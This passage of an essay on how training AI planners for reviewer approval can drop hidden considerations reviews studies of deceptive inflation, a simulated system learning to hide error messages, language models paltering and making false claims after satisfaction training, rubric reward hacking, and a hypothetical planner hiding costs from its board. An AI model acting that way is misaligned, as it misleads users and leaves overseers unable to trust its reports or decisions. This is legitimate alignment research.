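In the resulting equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. When the line is worth 1 and the timetable 4, the planner recommends the line a third of the time. This raises the average worth of a recommended timetable to exactly 5.2, which leaves the director indifferent between accepting and rejecting it. She accepts it a quarter of the time and always accepts the line. The planner is then indifferent between the two recommendations, because a one-in-four chance of getting 4 is worth as much as a certain 1.

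Che and colleagues call this behaviour *pandering*. The planner wants the better reform and knows which one it is, but sometimes recommends the worse one because the director will accept it. The director gets 5.75 on average. If the planner were always honest, she would accept the line when it was worth 7, keep the present network otherwise, and average 6.1. Pandering increases as the present network becomes more valuable to her, and once keeping it is worth more than 5.5, she rejects every recommendation.

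A planner that optimized only for acceptance would do even more damage. It would recommend the line every time, and the city would get 4 on average. A director who noticed this would ignore the planner altogether.

In the model, the direction of the bias depends on what the reviewer believes about the benefits she can't see, so it isn't necessarily towards whatever is easiest to describe. If she thinks those benefits are usually small, she will find a plan that depends on them conditionally worse-looking, but if she thinks they might be enormous, the plan could look better to her. The distortion also depends on her being unable to check, and Che and colleagues note that their problem would become trivial if she could observe a project's value after the adviser recommended it.

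### Information that cannot travel up a hierarchy

The adviser in that model gets its information without effort. An AI planner that works as an agent has to choose what to look into, such as the dispatchers' logs or the cost of new buses. Stein (2000), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, asks when people inside a firm will bother to find things out.

He calls information *soft* if nobody except the person who produced it can directly verify it. A loan officer in Little Rock, for example, may get to know the president of a small company and conclude that he is honest, prudent and hardworking. The officer can't prove this in a report to his superiors. Home loans depend mostly on hard information, such as the income on the borrower's tax returns.

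In Stein's model, a bank has two divisions, say Tulsa and Little Rock, with two projects each, and every project is equally likely to be good or bad. Managers can work to find out which of their projects are good. A manager who runs his own small bank can always use what he learns. In a large bank, the chief executive may move Little Rock's money to Tulsa because she thinks prospects are better there, which makes the Little Rock manager's research useless. If she always recognises a division whose projects are both good and gives it all the money, research is worth a quarter less to each manager than in a small bank.

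Hard information has the opposite effect, because a manager who can prove that his projects are good gets more money to lend. With Stein's illustrative numbers, knowing which projects are good adds 0.02 to the return on a fixed budget. If the manager can always prove what he finds, the prospect of a larger budget is worth at least another 0.25 to him. He would look for provable facts even if his searches succeeded only a tenth as often. But much of his gain comes at the expense of the other division, so the bank as a whole may lose. Stein expects such managers to work hard on well-documented reports that are not very informative.

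Stein reviews research on American banks up to 2000, and it mostly fits the model. Small banks put a much larger share of their assets into loans to small businesses, and when a large bank bought a small one, this lending tended to fall significantly. The large banks do not seem to have been dropping bad loans. Sapienza found no relationship between a borrower's credit quality and its chance of losing its loan after a merger, and Berger and colleagues found that other local banks took over many of the loans.

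Size alone does not explain the pattern. DeYoung, Goldberg and White found that, among banks of similar size and age, those with more branches made fewer loans to small businesses. The most direct evidence comes from Cole, Goldberg and White's survey of how banks approved these loans. Banks with over a billion dollars in assets relied mainly on standard criteria from financial statements, while small banks gave more weight to their impression of the borrower's character.

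These comparisons can't show whether loan officers in large banks knew about good borrowers and failed to act, or stopped getting to know them. Stein's model predicts that they stopped getting to know them. If the same holds for AI planners, training on checkable claims would also affect what they investigate. A planner might stop reading the dispatchers' logs and so never learn about the two drivers who wait for each other. This pressure is probably weaker on an AI planner than on a loan officer, because reading another thousand pages takes an AI very little effort.

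The banking evidence also suggests that soft information can become hard information. Petersen and Rajan found that the average distance between small firms and their bankers grew from 16 miles in the 1970s to 68 miles in the 1990s. They took this as a sign that banks were using more hard information, and Stein points to credit scoring and better information technology. AI planners could speed up this change by turning scattered records into figures that a reviewer can check.

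### Training on what the reviewer can see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model the training process in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their AI system observes everything relevant to its task, but the person rating it sees only part of what happens. She forms a belief about the rest and prefers whatever seems better on average given that belief. Training then rewards the system for how good its work appears to her.

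Applied to plans, the model gives each one a true worth and an apparent worth. If the apparent worth is higher, the reviewer overestimates the plan by the difference, and if it is lower, she underestimates it. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained planner with the best possible one:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the reviewer overestimates the trained planner's plans by more on average, and that these plans have a higher apparent worth.
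- *Overjustification* means that the reviewer underestimates the trained planner's plans by less on average, but that these plans have a lower true worth.

They proved that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training on apparent worth produces a planner that is not truly the best, and the truly best planner would not have won on apparent worth. The reasoning is short. On average,

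apparent worth = true worth + overestimate − underestimate

The trained planner has higher apparent worth than the best planner but lower true worth. Reviewers must therefore overestimate the trained planner's worth more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best planner's. A larger overestimate is called deceptive inflation, and a smaller underestimate is called overjustification.

The clinic merger can produce either failure, depending on what the board assumes about the families when the description doesn't mention them. Suppose the merger is worth 10 without the nurses' village hours. The hours add a benefit of 5 and a cost of 2, but the board can see only the cost.

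| What the board assumes | Plan | True worth | Apparent worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody visits the families | Keeps the hours | 13 | 8 |
| Nobody visits the families | Drops the hours | 10 | 10 |
| Nurses visit the families anyway | Keeps the hours | 13 | 13 |
| Nurses visit the families anyway | Drops the hours | 10 | 15 |

A trusting board assumes that the visits will go on, so it overestimates the plan without the hours by 5. This is deceptive inflation, which, despite its name, requires neither a false statement nor an intention to mislead.

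A suspicious board, which assumes that nobody visits the families, correctly judges the plan without the hours. It would have underestimated the better plan by 5, so choosing the worse one counts as overjustification, even though the planner offers no justification. Both boards prefer the plan without the hours by 2, which is the hours' visible cost.

The more common kind of overjustification is spending resources to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues imagine a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser explaining last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. A bus planner might likewise propose an expensive certification of its timetable when the money would do more good if spent on extra evening buses.

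The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the reviewer, that her choices follow a standard formula, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the planner with the highest apparent worth. It also assumes that she does not know how the planner tends to behave. If she knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly about the consequences, apparent and true worth would agree on average. Real training stops well short of the optimum, so the theorem establishes the direction of the pressure but not how much it changes a planner.

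Lang and colleagues tested the idea only in very small simulations with an artificial reviewer. In one, a system installed software and could hide its error messages. It learned to hide them when the reviewer thought a missing message probably meant the system had skipped the step, and it stopped when the reviewer was suspicious enough.

### Would a sceptical reviewer solve the problem?

That result suggests a serious objection to premise 5. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published models in 1981 in which a sceptical buyer can make a self-interested seller reveal everything. If the same reasoning applied to plans, a planner that aimed only for approval would still tell the reviewer what it knew.

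Suppose each timetable has a reliability grade from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the planner can prove the grade with no effort. If the director assumed that an unstated grade was the average, 3, a planner with a 4 or a 5 would prove it. Unstated grades would then range only from 1 to 3 and average 2, so a planner with a 3 would also reveal it. The remaining grades, 1 and 2, average 1.5, so a planner with a 2 would do better by revealing it too. Only the worst timetable would then come without a grade, so the director could infer that an unstated grade was a 1.

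This works well for any benefit that the planner can prove and the director knows to ask about. If the health authority's planner could prove that the nurses' hours helped families, a sceptical board would mark down any draft that did not mention them. The board would then see the harm in cutting the hours, and premise 4 would no longer favour the cut.

But tacit and systemic considerations are often impossible to prove in this way. Any draft can claim to preserve the nurses' contact with families, so the board learns nothing when a draft leaves the claim out. A more sceptical board only moves from the lower half of the table to the upper half, where it still prefers the plan without the hours. For many systemic effects, the reviewer also has no reason to suspect an omission. A board that has never considered that several closures could strain the same ambulances won't notice when a description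 leaves this out.

The reasoning also weakens when the planner might have nothing to show. In Stein's model, a manager with two bad projects stays quiet, but so does a manager who found no hard information. If managers have hard information half the time, silence raises the chance that both projects are bad from 25 percent to only 40 percent, so the chief executive can't safely assume the worst.

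People may not be sceptical enough even when proof is available. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple laboratory game in which one player had private information and chose whether to disclose it to another, the receiver. The informed players revealed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback.

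The players were not professional reviewers. A transport director who approves several timetables a year may get the feedback she needs, but a health board that merges its clinics once in a generation will not. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". Reviewers of AI plans could use similar help with matters that a planner could prove, because training would adapt the planner to how sceptical they actually are.

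### Comparing a model's answers with its beliefs

All of these models assume that the planner keeps the information it leaves out. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this assumption holds for language models trained on ratings. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth.

Their main experiment used a simulated shop, where a user wanted a product with a particular feature but could see only the prices. The researchers varied whether the AI assistant's information about the products showed that the cheapest one had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or showed neither. They tested two small language models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded user satisfaction.

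For Llama-3-8b, false or unfounded claims that the product had the feature became much more common:

| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

This could mean that training had confused the model about the products. To find out, the researchers asked it separate multiple-choice questions and measured the probability it gave to the answer that a statement was true. They treated this probability, p, as the model's belief, and recorded its claim to the user, y, as 1 for true and 0 for false. Their index of indifference to truth is

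index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

If the model says a product has a feature whenever it thinks the probability is 90 percent, and denies it whenever it thinks the probability is 10 percent, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it makes the claim equally often whatever it believes, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1. A model that consistently lied would also score 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs, but in the opposite direction.

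The index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth, rather than confused about it. Users were happier, and more than 80 percent of the trained model's answers received the top rating. This supports premise 5, because training on satisfaction changed the model's answers while much of its knowledge remained.

The study also measured *paltering*, the use of true statements to give a misleading impression, which fits the argument about plans better than false claims do. In one of its examples, an assistant mentions a fund's strong past returns but omits the high risks. In the shop experiment, paltering increased more than the other three misleading habits the study tracked. It also became more harmful, as its estimated effect on the value of the user's purchase went from −0.49 to −0.89. On a broader set of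 2,400 scenarios, though, paltering rose by only 7.9 percent.

An AI grader identified these habits. It agreed with the majority of human judges 70 to 90 percent of the time, but the judges often disagreed with one another, so the exact figures are uncertain. The measure of belief is also indirect, because a multiple-choice answer is still the model's output. The assistant read the facts about each product shortly before it answered, whereas a planner might have to combine years of records.

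Both Llama models are several years old and far less capable than current planners. Better reasoning might help a newer planner use what it knows, but it did not reliably do so in the larger models that Liang and colleagues tested. When they told several models to reason before answering, paltering and empty rhetoric consistently increased, with paltering up 11.5 percent in OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Every misleading habit became more common when the models had to serve both a user and an institution with conflicting interests. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiments show that a model's answers can fail to reflect what it knows, but not how often this happens in current systems.

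### Training planners to care about more than approval

Developers do not have to aim at approval. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the revised document, models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions and consider the circumstances of the people affected. A planner that did this would consider the young mother in the village even if the board never asked about her.

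OpenAI's updated Model Spec rejects training for approval almost explicitly. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people most need its abilities, in cases they did not fully anticipate. This is close to the worry that a planner may leave out considerations it knows about.

The Model Spec states an aim that OpenAI does not claim to have achieved. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text and it is exploring new training methods.

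Whatever method they use, developers need a way to tell whether a planner has acquired the right motive. Lang and colleagues show that ratings may not contain this information, even if a developer knows exactly what the reviewer saw and believed. If two mergers look identical to the board, but nurses visit families under only one of them, developers can't learn from the board's ratings how much the board would have valued the visits.

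However, language models also learn a great deal about what people value from ordinary writing. Developers could train a planner to act on this knowledge in cases where people can check the results, and hope that the habit carries over to clinic mergers. That hope is reasonable, and the transport example suggests that the motive need not be perfect.

Caring about outcomes is not enough to stop a planner from pandering. The planner in Che and colleagues' model cares about the worth of every reform but still panders, because it wants some reform to go ahead. The director would do better with a planner that ranked the reforms honestly, even when this led her to reject the better one. Honesty and transparency, which are among the five values in the new Model Spec, could matter as much here as care for the people affected.

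A planner that cares about the villages could also go wrong by overruling the board. It might keep the nurses' hours and hide their cost elsewhere in the budget because it has decided the board would really want this. The passage Mowshowitz quotes also warns against this, because a model that substitutes its own judgement for people's undermines their ability to choose. The model should point out consequences they have overlooked and leave the decision to them. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's models should flag disagreements with decisions, although users can now override the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects.

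In the clinic merger, the planner would warn the board that the new centre will probably end the nurses' contact with families, and say that it can't prove how much this matters. The board could then investigate or knowingly accept the risk. But a draft with this warning looks worse than the same draft without it. Unless reviewers reward such warnings, training on reviewers' approval will tend to remove the warnings too.

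## What experiments on graded plans and answers have found

Several experiments have tested parts of this argument. In two, researchers trained language models to satisfy rubrics and then had other judges assess the results. In another, experts carried out research ideas that reviewers had already rated as written proposals, so the researchers could compare those ratings with how the ideas turned out.

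### Training a planner to satisfy rubrics

Research plans are a useful test case because it can take months to find out whether one is good. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a language model to write them. One plan's goal, for example, was to design a system that automatically improves the instructions AI models read before they use a software tool.

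The rubrics came from published papers. For each paper, one language model wrote a research goal and a list of possible criteria, and another model picked the ten best. In the example about tool instructions, half the criteria cover requirements stated in the goal, such as full automation, and the rest cover things the goal didn't mention, such as a way to decide when to stop revising.

The AI grader was a frozen copy of the planner from before training. Only the grader had access to the rubric. For each criterion, it also checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, including being specific, having no overlooked flaws and being efficient in cost and effort. A criterion counted as met only if that part of the plan broke none of the guidelines. The plan's reward was the share of criteria it met.

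In early trials, training made the plans much longer. A longer plan is more likely to touch on any given criterion, and AI graders also tend to give longer text higher scores. The researchers therefore capped the planner's final plan at 750 words but did not limit its reasoning beforehand. A plan over the cap lost one point from a reward that otherwise ranged from 0 to 1.

Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans by the trained and untrained planners for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair, and each had 45 minutes per judgement.

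| What the experts compared | Comparisons won by the trained planner |
|---|---|
| Meeting the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Predicted research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness of the investigation | 72.5% |
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The experts gave the trained planner's plans an average of 7.89 out of 10 and the untrained planner's 7.31. They remarked that the trained planner often tested implicit aspects of the goal more rigorously. The untrained planner's plans were simpler, but they were often vague or ignored a stated constraint. Training on a rubric made the plans more complex, but it also led the planner to address some considerations that the goal didn't mention, which counts against a strong version of premise 1.

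Some of the gain on requirements may come from models paraphrasing the question. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PaperGym* that a model can earn the reward this way when a question and its criteria come from the same content. They report that this leakage affects 11.9 to 34.1 percent of criteria in existing datasets.

During training, Goel and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude-4-Sonnet, score the plans, but didn't use its scores in the reward. Both graders' scores rose at first. After about step 120, the training grader's scores kept rising, but the stronger grader's scores stopped rising with them. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the researchers suspect led the weaker grader to score them too highly. The experts saw plans from the step 100 version, so the loss of feasibility had already appeared before the two graders diverged.

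The two graders also disagreed about efficiency in cost and effort, with the training grader's scores rising and the stronger grader's falling. Efficiency declined even though it was one of the seven guidelines, because the training grader judged it badly.

This result does not clearly support premise 5, which is about planners that know what they leave out. The training grader was a copy of the planner, so if the copy could not tell that the plans were becoming wasteful, the planner may not have known either.

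The effects of the planner's training also carried over to other subjects. A version trained only on medical papers improved its scores on machine learning goals by about 15 percent. These figures come from AI graders, which agreed only modestly with the experts on individual comparisons. Still, they suggest that a planner trained on rubrics for one kind of plan could show the same tendency toward thoroughness when planning a clinic merger.

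### Better scores for worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a sharper conflict between a rubric and overall quality. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions, each with its own rubric, and ran a similar experiment with science questions.

The model wrote answers rather than plans. An answer is the finished product, so a careful judge can in principle find all its faults in the text, which is not true of a plan description.

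A rubric score can be too high because the grader credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. To measure this, the researchers trained the model with either a weaker or a stronger AI grader and checked the grader's decisions against a panel of three frontier models. They looked at criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. With the weaker grader, the share of these that all three panel models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent over the medical training. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

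Both graders made similar mistakes. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a compound requirement, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted the right general topic in place of the exact claim. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, learned to exploit the weaker grader to about the same extent.

A score can also mislead when the grader applies the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out something important. This case is closer to the argument about plans, because a more accurate grader would not fix it. The researchers compared answers from the medical model trained with the stronger grader to answers from the untrained model. The three AI systems on the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they judged without it.

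The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the balance of the rubrics explains this. They sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Only 8.6 percent rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can easily list facts a good answer contains, but could hardly list every way an answer might mislead.

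After training, the model satisfied 42.5 percent of the criteria for including something, weighted by importance, up from 27.6 percent. On the criteria for avoiding something, it fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Scores for disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, improved most, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, but the panel did not rate the answers as any safer.

The answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. When the model met more of the criteria for including something, its answer to the same question tended to be longer and contain more false claims. The proportion of false claims did not show this pattern, so the model apparently made more mistakes mainly because it said more.

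This evidence has several weaknesses. AI systems did all the judging, and the researchers trained each version of the model only once. When judging without the rubric, the AI systems were also told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model. Nobody trained the same model on a more balanced rubric, so the link between the rubric's balance and the drop in quality remains a correlation.

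The decline was also smaller on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with criteria written by physicians, where overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench gives more weight to avoiding faults, but this cannot explain the smaller decline, because the model had not trained on HealthBench's criteria and the judges did not use them for these ratings. The questions may have led the model to pad its answers less, since the answers grew by a factor of only 1.7.

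The model's score on the physicians' criteria rose from 0.21 to 0.32, so training brought some real improvement. But the two kinds of judging still conflicted, which fits what Spangher and colleagues found: written criteria miss part of what people value in a text.

### Testing forecasts by carrying out the ideas

Neither training experiment shows what happens when someone carries out a plan. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 experts to each carry out one randomly assigned idea for research on language models, without knowing where it came from. An AI system had written 24 of the ideas and human researchers the other 19.

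The experts spent an average of 103 hours running experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the core method. Other experts then reviewed the results, again without knowing who had written the idea. Reviewers had already scored the same ideas as written proposals, so the researchers could compare scores from before and after the experiments. All scores are out of 10.

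| Rating | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four ratings. The AI ideas had scored higher as proposals but ended up slightly lower. For example, their final effectiveness score was 4.13, compared with 4.78 for the human ideas.

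None of these final differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted each idea once. When they counted all 181 reviews, the human ideas scored significantly higher on every measure except novelty, but that method treats four or five reviews of the same project as independent evidence. The safer conclusion is that the AI ideas lost their apparent advantage but were not necessarily worse.

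Chance may explain part of the drop. The AI ideas that experts carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness as proposals, while the larger sets they came from averaged about 5.5. The human ideas that experts carried out had averaged 4.83, below their group's average of 5.10. When ratings are unreliable, unusually high scores tend to fall and unusually low ones tend to rise when the ideas are rated again. Even if the first ratings had been pure noise, this would account for only about 0.8 points of the 1.8-point difference between the change in the AI ideas' scores and the change in the human ideas' scores.

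### Were the AI ideas selected for approval?

The drop would support the argument about selection only if someone had chosen the AI ideas because they looked good on paper. The ideas came from an earlier experiment by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics. Only about 200 per topic remained after they removed near-duplicates.

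An AI ranker then compared the written proposals in pairs over five rounds, and human reviewers read the top-ranked ones. In an earlier test on pairs of conference submissions, one accepted and one rejected, the ranker had picked the accepted paper 71.4 percent of the time. In another version of the experiment, one of the researchers picked the best proposals himself. In both versions, the ideas were chosen from their written descriptions.

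The selection was probably weak, though. When Si and colleagues tested the ranker on the ideas in their own study, it told the highest-rated from the lowest-rated only 53.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so it could not have pushed the ideas far towards what human reviewers liked. No expert carried out a random sample of unselected AI ideas, so nobody knows whether their scores would have dropped as much. The human writers also had a reason to please reviewers, because the five best-rated ideas each earned a $1,000 bonus.

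The execution study is therefore weak evidence about selection, but good evidence that premise 2 (reviewers decide before they know the outcome) matters. Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the finished projects noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, high computing costs and results that might not generalise. Reviewers had almost entirely overlooked these weaknesses when they read the proposals.

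One AI proposal called for native speakers of several languages to evaluate a model's output. A reviewer wrote that this "could be a major contribution", and the planned evaluation helped the idea earn a high score for excitement. The expert who carried out the idea used an AI grader instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Experts replaced a planned human evaluation in this way for six of the AI ideas and none of the human ideas. Leaving out those six did not change the main result.

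This shows how a feature that is easy to describe can win approval even when it is impractical. But the reviewers of the proposals did not systematically prefer infeasible ideas. Si and colleagues found that overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. By the earlier calculation for picking the best of many drafts, selecting on these overall scores would leave feasibility almost unchanged on average. Something else must explain why feasibility fell when Goel and colleagues trained a planner, plausibly the pressure to satisfy many criteria at once.

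### Crowding out

In the forests Scott describes, pressure to produce what officials counted led foresters to remove species. In the two training experiments, by contrast, the research planner added experiments and details, and the medical model added facts and disclaimers. The difference probably comes from what was measured. The timber tables counted one product, which gave foresters a reason to remove every other plant, while a rubric with ten criteria rewards a planner for including ten things.

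The losses therefore came from crowding out. Extra material uses up words, the reader's attention or the time of the person doing the work. This is consistent with the budget model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell.

For example, an AI bus planner trained on a long rubric might add a night route, an express service and a shuttle to the hospital, each of which satisfies a criterion. To make room for them, it might remove the spare minutes that let one driver wait for another. The resulting network would not look simple or uniform, but this informal practice would still disappear.

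Feasibility also fits the definition of a systemic consideration. Each extra experiment in a research plan may be sensible, but together they may be more than one student can finish. A reviewer who goes through a rubric item by item can approve every part without checking whether one student could finish the whole plan. The same is true of conciseness, because no single sentence makes an answer too long.

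Limiting length does not necessarily prevent this. The plans in the study by Goel and colleagues became more complicated even under the 750-word cap. A word limit may lead a planner to pack more steps into the same space.

Despite the extra steps, the experts thought the trained planner's plans would lead to better research in 73.4 percent of comparisons. If they were right, training improved the plans on balance, which is consistent with the five premises.

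There are two reasons for caution about that forecast. The question asked which plan would do better if someone implemented it "to the word", which ignores the risk that a student would never finish the more complicated one. The experience of Si and colleagues also suggests that experts are poor at predicting results from a proposal. But their finding does not show that the untrained planner was better, because AI systems wrote both plans in each comparison, and both might have fallen short of expectations by the same amount.

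These experiments provide less evidence about tacit considerations. Feasibility, accuracy and brevity are easy to name, and the judges noticed when any of them declined. None of the ratings would have reflected a consideration that the judges also could not see.

### Evidence from newer models

The models in the two training experiments are small and much less capable than current frontier systems. Two studies from October 2026 used newer models, but neither trained a planner on approval.

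Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, built a system in which several AI agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, debate a research proposal. Two other frontier models compared its proposals with those from three rival systems on 100 topics. They ranked the new system first for novelty, significance and expected effectiveness, but second for feasibility, behind AI Scientist-v2. In that comparison, 80.1 percent of the graders' explanations that addressed feasibility favoured AI Scientist-v2. The graders objected to the scale of the new system's studies and to its use of human annotators and custom experiments.

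This resembles the trade-off in the trained research planner, but it appeared without any training on approval. Ambitious proposals may be harder to carry out, so part of the complexity that Goel and colleagues observed could be a normal result of more thorough planning rather than a distortion caused by the grader.

The debate also resembled revising a plan until a reviewer accepts it. The agents wrote a draft, a critic listed its weaknesses, and the agents revised it over several rounds. Ma and colleagues compared the full system with a version in which one agent drafted and revised the proposal alone. On 30 topics, with ties counted as half a win, the single agent won 19.2 percent of comparisons on novelty, 11.7 percent on expected effectiveness, and 51.7 percent on feasibility.

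Repeated criticism therefore led the grader to rate the proposals higher, with almost no loss of feasibility. This is evidence against the idea that pressure for approval always makes proposals less practical. However, the critic's instructions included feasibility, so the agents had a reason to preserve it. The researchers also told the graders to ignore length and formatting, and nobody carried out the proposals.

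Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, tested whether an AI grader can recognise ideas that researchers went on to pursue. They collected 26 early research ideas and the next version of each that the original researchers carried out, with the results removed. A language model rewrote each early idea in a single attempt, without testing anything. The grader compared the two versions in both orders, and Li and Chen counted a preference only if it was the same each time.

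The grader preferred the researchers' version in 13 pairs and the untested rewrite in 10, and was inconsistent in the other three. The rewrites were longer, averaging 641 words to the researchers' 504, but the grader strongly favoured the researchers' versions on novelty (19 to 3) and excitement (21 to 4). It slightly favoured the rewrites on feasibility and effectiveness, but neither difference was statistically significant. An AI grader that sees only the text evidently does not always prefer the longer or less tested proposal.

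A small pilot by Li and Chen illustrates the visible disadvantage that premise 4 requires. One system had to cite the literature behind each change to an idea, while a competing system had no access to the literature and made bolder claims. The grader repeatedly counted the citations against the first system's proposals. It once objected that an earlier paper had already reported the main hypothesis, which it knew only because the proposal cited that paper. The clinic planner's warning to its board could count against the planner in the same way. The pilot covered only three ideas, and the competing system also produced far more text, so the pilot shows that this can happen but not how often.

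### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have chosen a consideration that a planner knows about, trained the planner on approval, and then checked how the consideration figures in the finished plan. Researchers might be able to do this with a case like the clinic merger.

They would build a simulated health district in which they could calculate the true effects of any plan, and include two considerations, one systemic and one tacit. The systemic one would be the strain on ambulances when several clinics close. The tacit one would be the value of nurses' regular contact with families, which no document would state but a planner could learn from years of visit notes and hospital admissions. The reviewers would see costs, staffing and travel times, but nothing that let them check either effect.

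Next, the researchers would have to confirm that the planner represented both considerations. In separate sessions, they could ask it to predict hospital admissions with and without the nurses' village hours. The effect should be large in some simulated districts, small in others and absent in a few. If the predictions followed these differences, the planner would have the relevant information rather than just repeating a general belief that nurses are useful. They would repeat the test after training.

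They would then train some copies of the planner on reviewers' approval and others on simulated outcomes. If the outcome-trained copies kept the nurses' hours in their plans, this would show that the planner could learn to act on the information it had. They would train a third group on approval in districts where the hours added nothing to the visible budget. If premise 4 is correct, approval would not push the hours out of those plans.

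Experiments should also vary the size of the hidden benefit. A planner that gives weight only to approval should drop the hours equally often whether they prevent one hospital admission a year or a hundred. One that also gives weight to the families' welfare should keep the hours when the benefit is large.

Finally, the researchers would check the description, the plan and the planner's knowledge separately. For the nurses' hours, the most informative results would be these:

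| Description mentions the benefit | Plan keeps the hours | Planner still predicts the benefit | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Only the description has lost the consideration |
| Yes | No | Yes | The description promises something the plan does not provide |
| No | No | Yes | The plan has lost something the planner still knows |
| No | No | No | Training may have removed the knowledge as well |

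If untrained planners kept the hours in 60 percent of plans and trained ones in 40 percent, about 100 independent plans from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. But plans from the same trained copy share its tendencies, so the researchers would need to repeat the training several times. They should also use a current frontier model, because a small model might fail the knowledge test before training.

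A simulation's designers can include only considerations they can define, so they would be able to describe the nurses' knowledge, even though it would be tacit for the reviewers and unstated in the records. The experiment could still refute premise 5 for the planner it tested if copies trained only on approval continued to keep the hours whenever the hidden benefit exceeded the visible cost.

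## What reviewers can change, and what each change costs

Reviewers have to judge AI plans before anyone runs that experiment. If selecting plans by whether reviewers approve them filters out whatever a description can't convey, the health authority's board might consider requiring less description. The planner could recommend keeping the nurses' village hours for reasons it can't put into words, and the board could accept the recommendation without an explanation.

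### Why ask for legible plans at all?

The board would then read the same sentence from a planner that had learned something from years of visit notes, one that had misread them, and one whose developer also sells scheduling software for village nurses. It could not tell them apart. Costs, staffing figures and travel times leave out a great deal, but someone can notice when they are wrong.

People outside the boardroom need descriptions too. If the plan lists a village as 25 minutes from the new centre, a resident who doubts the figure can drive the route and bring the result to a public meeting. If the planner gives no reason, she has nothing to dispute and a court has nothing to review. Somebody may also gain when a decision-maker stops looking, as DeLong's landlords profited from what Justinian could not see.

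Accepting unexplained claims would also make them useless as evidence. A claim that needs no support is the easiest thing for a planner to add to a draft. Once boards approved drafts because they made such claims, selection would make the claims more common, including in plans that do nothing for the villages.

Even so, a board should sometimes accept one. Suppose a measure costs *c*, brings a hidden benefit *b* if the planner is right, and does further harm *h* if the planner is wrong. If *p* is the probability that the planner is right, the measure is worth accepting on average when

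p × b > c + (1 − p) × h

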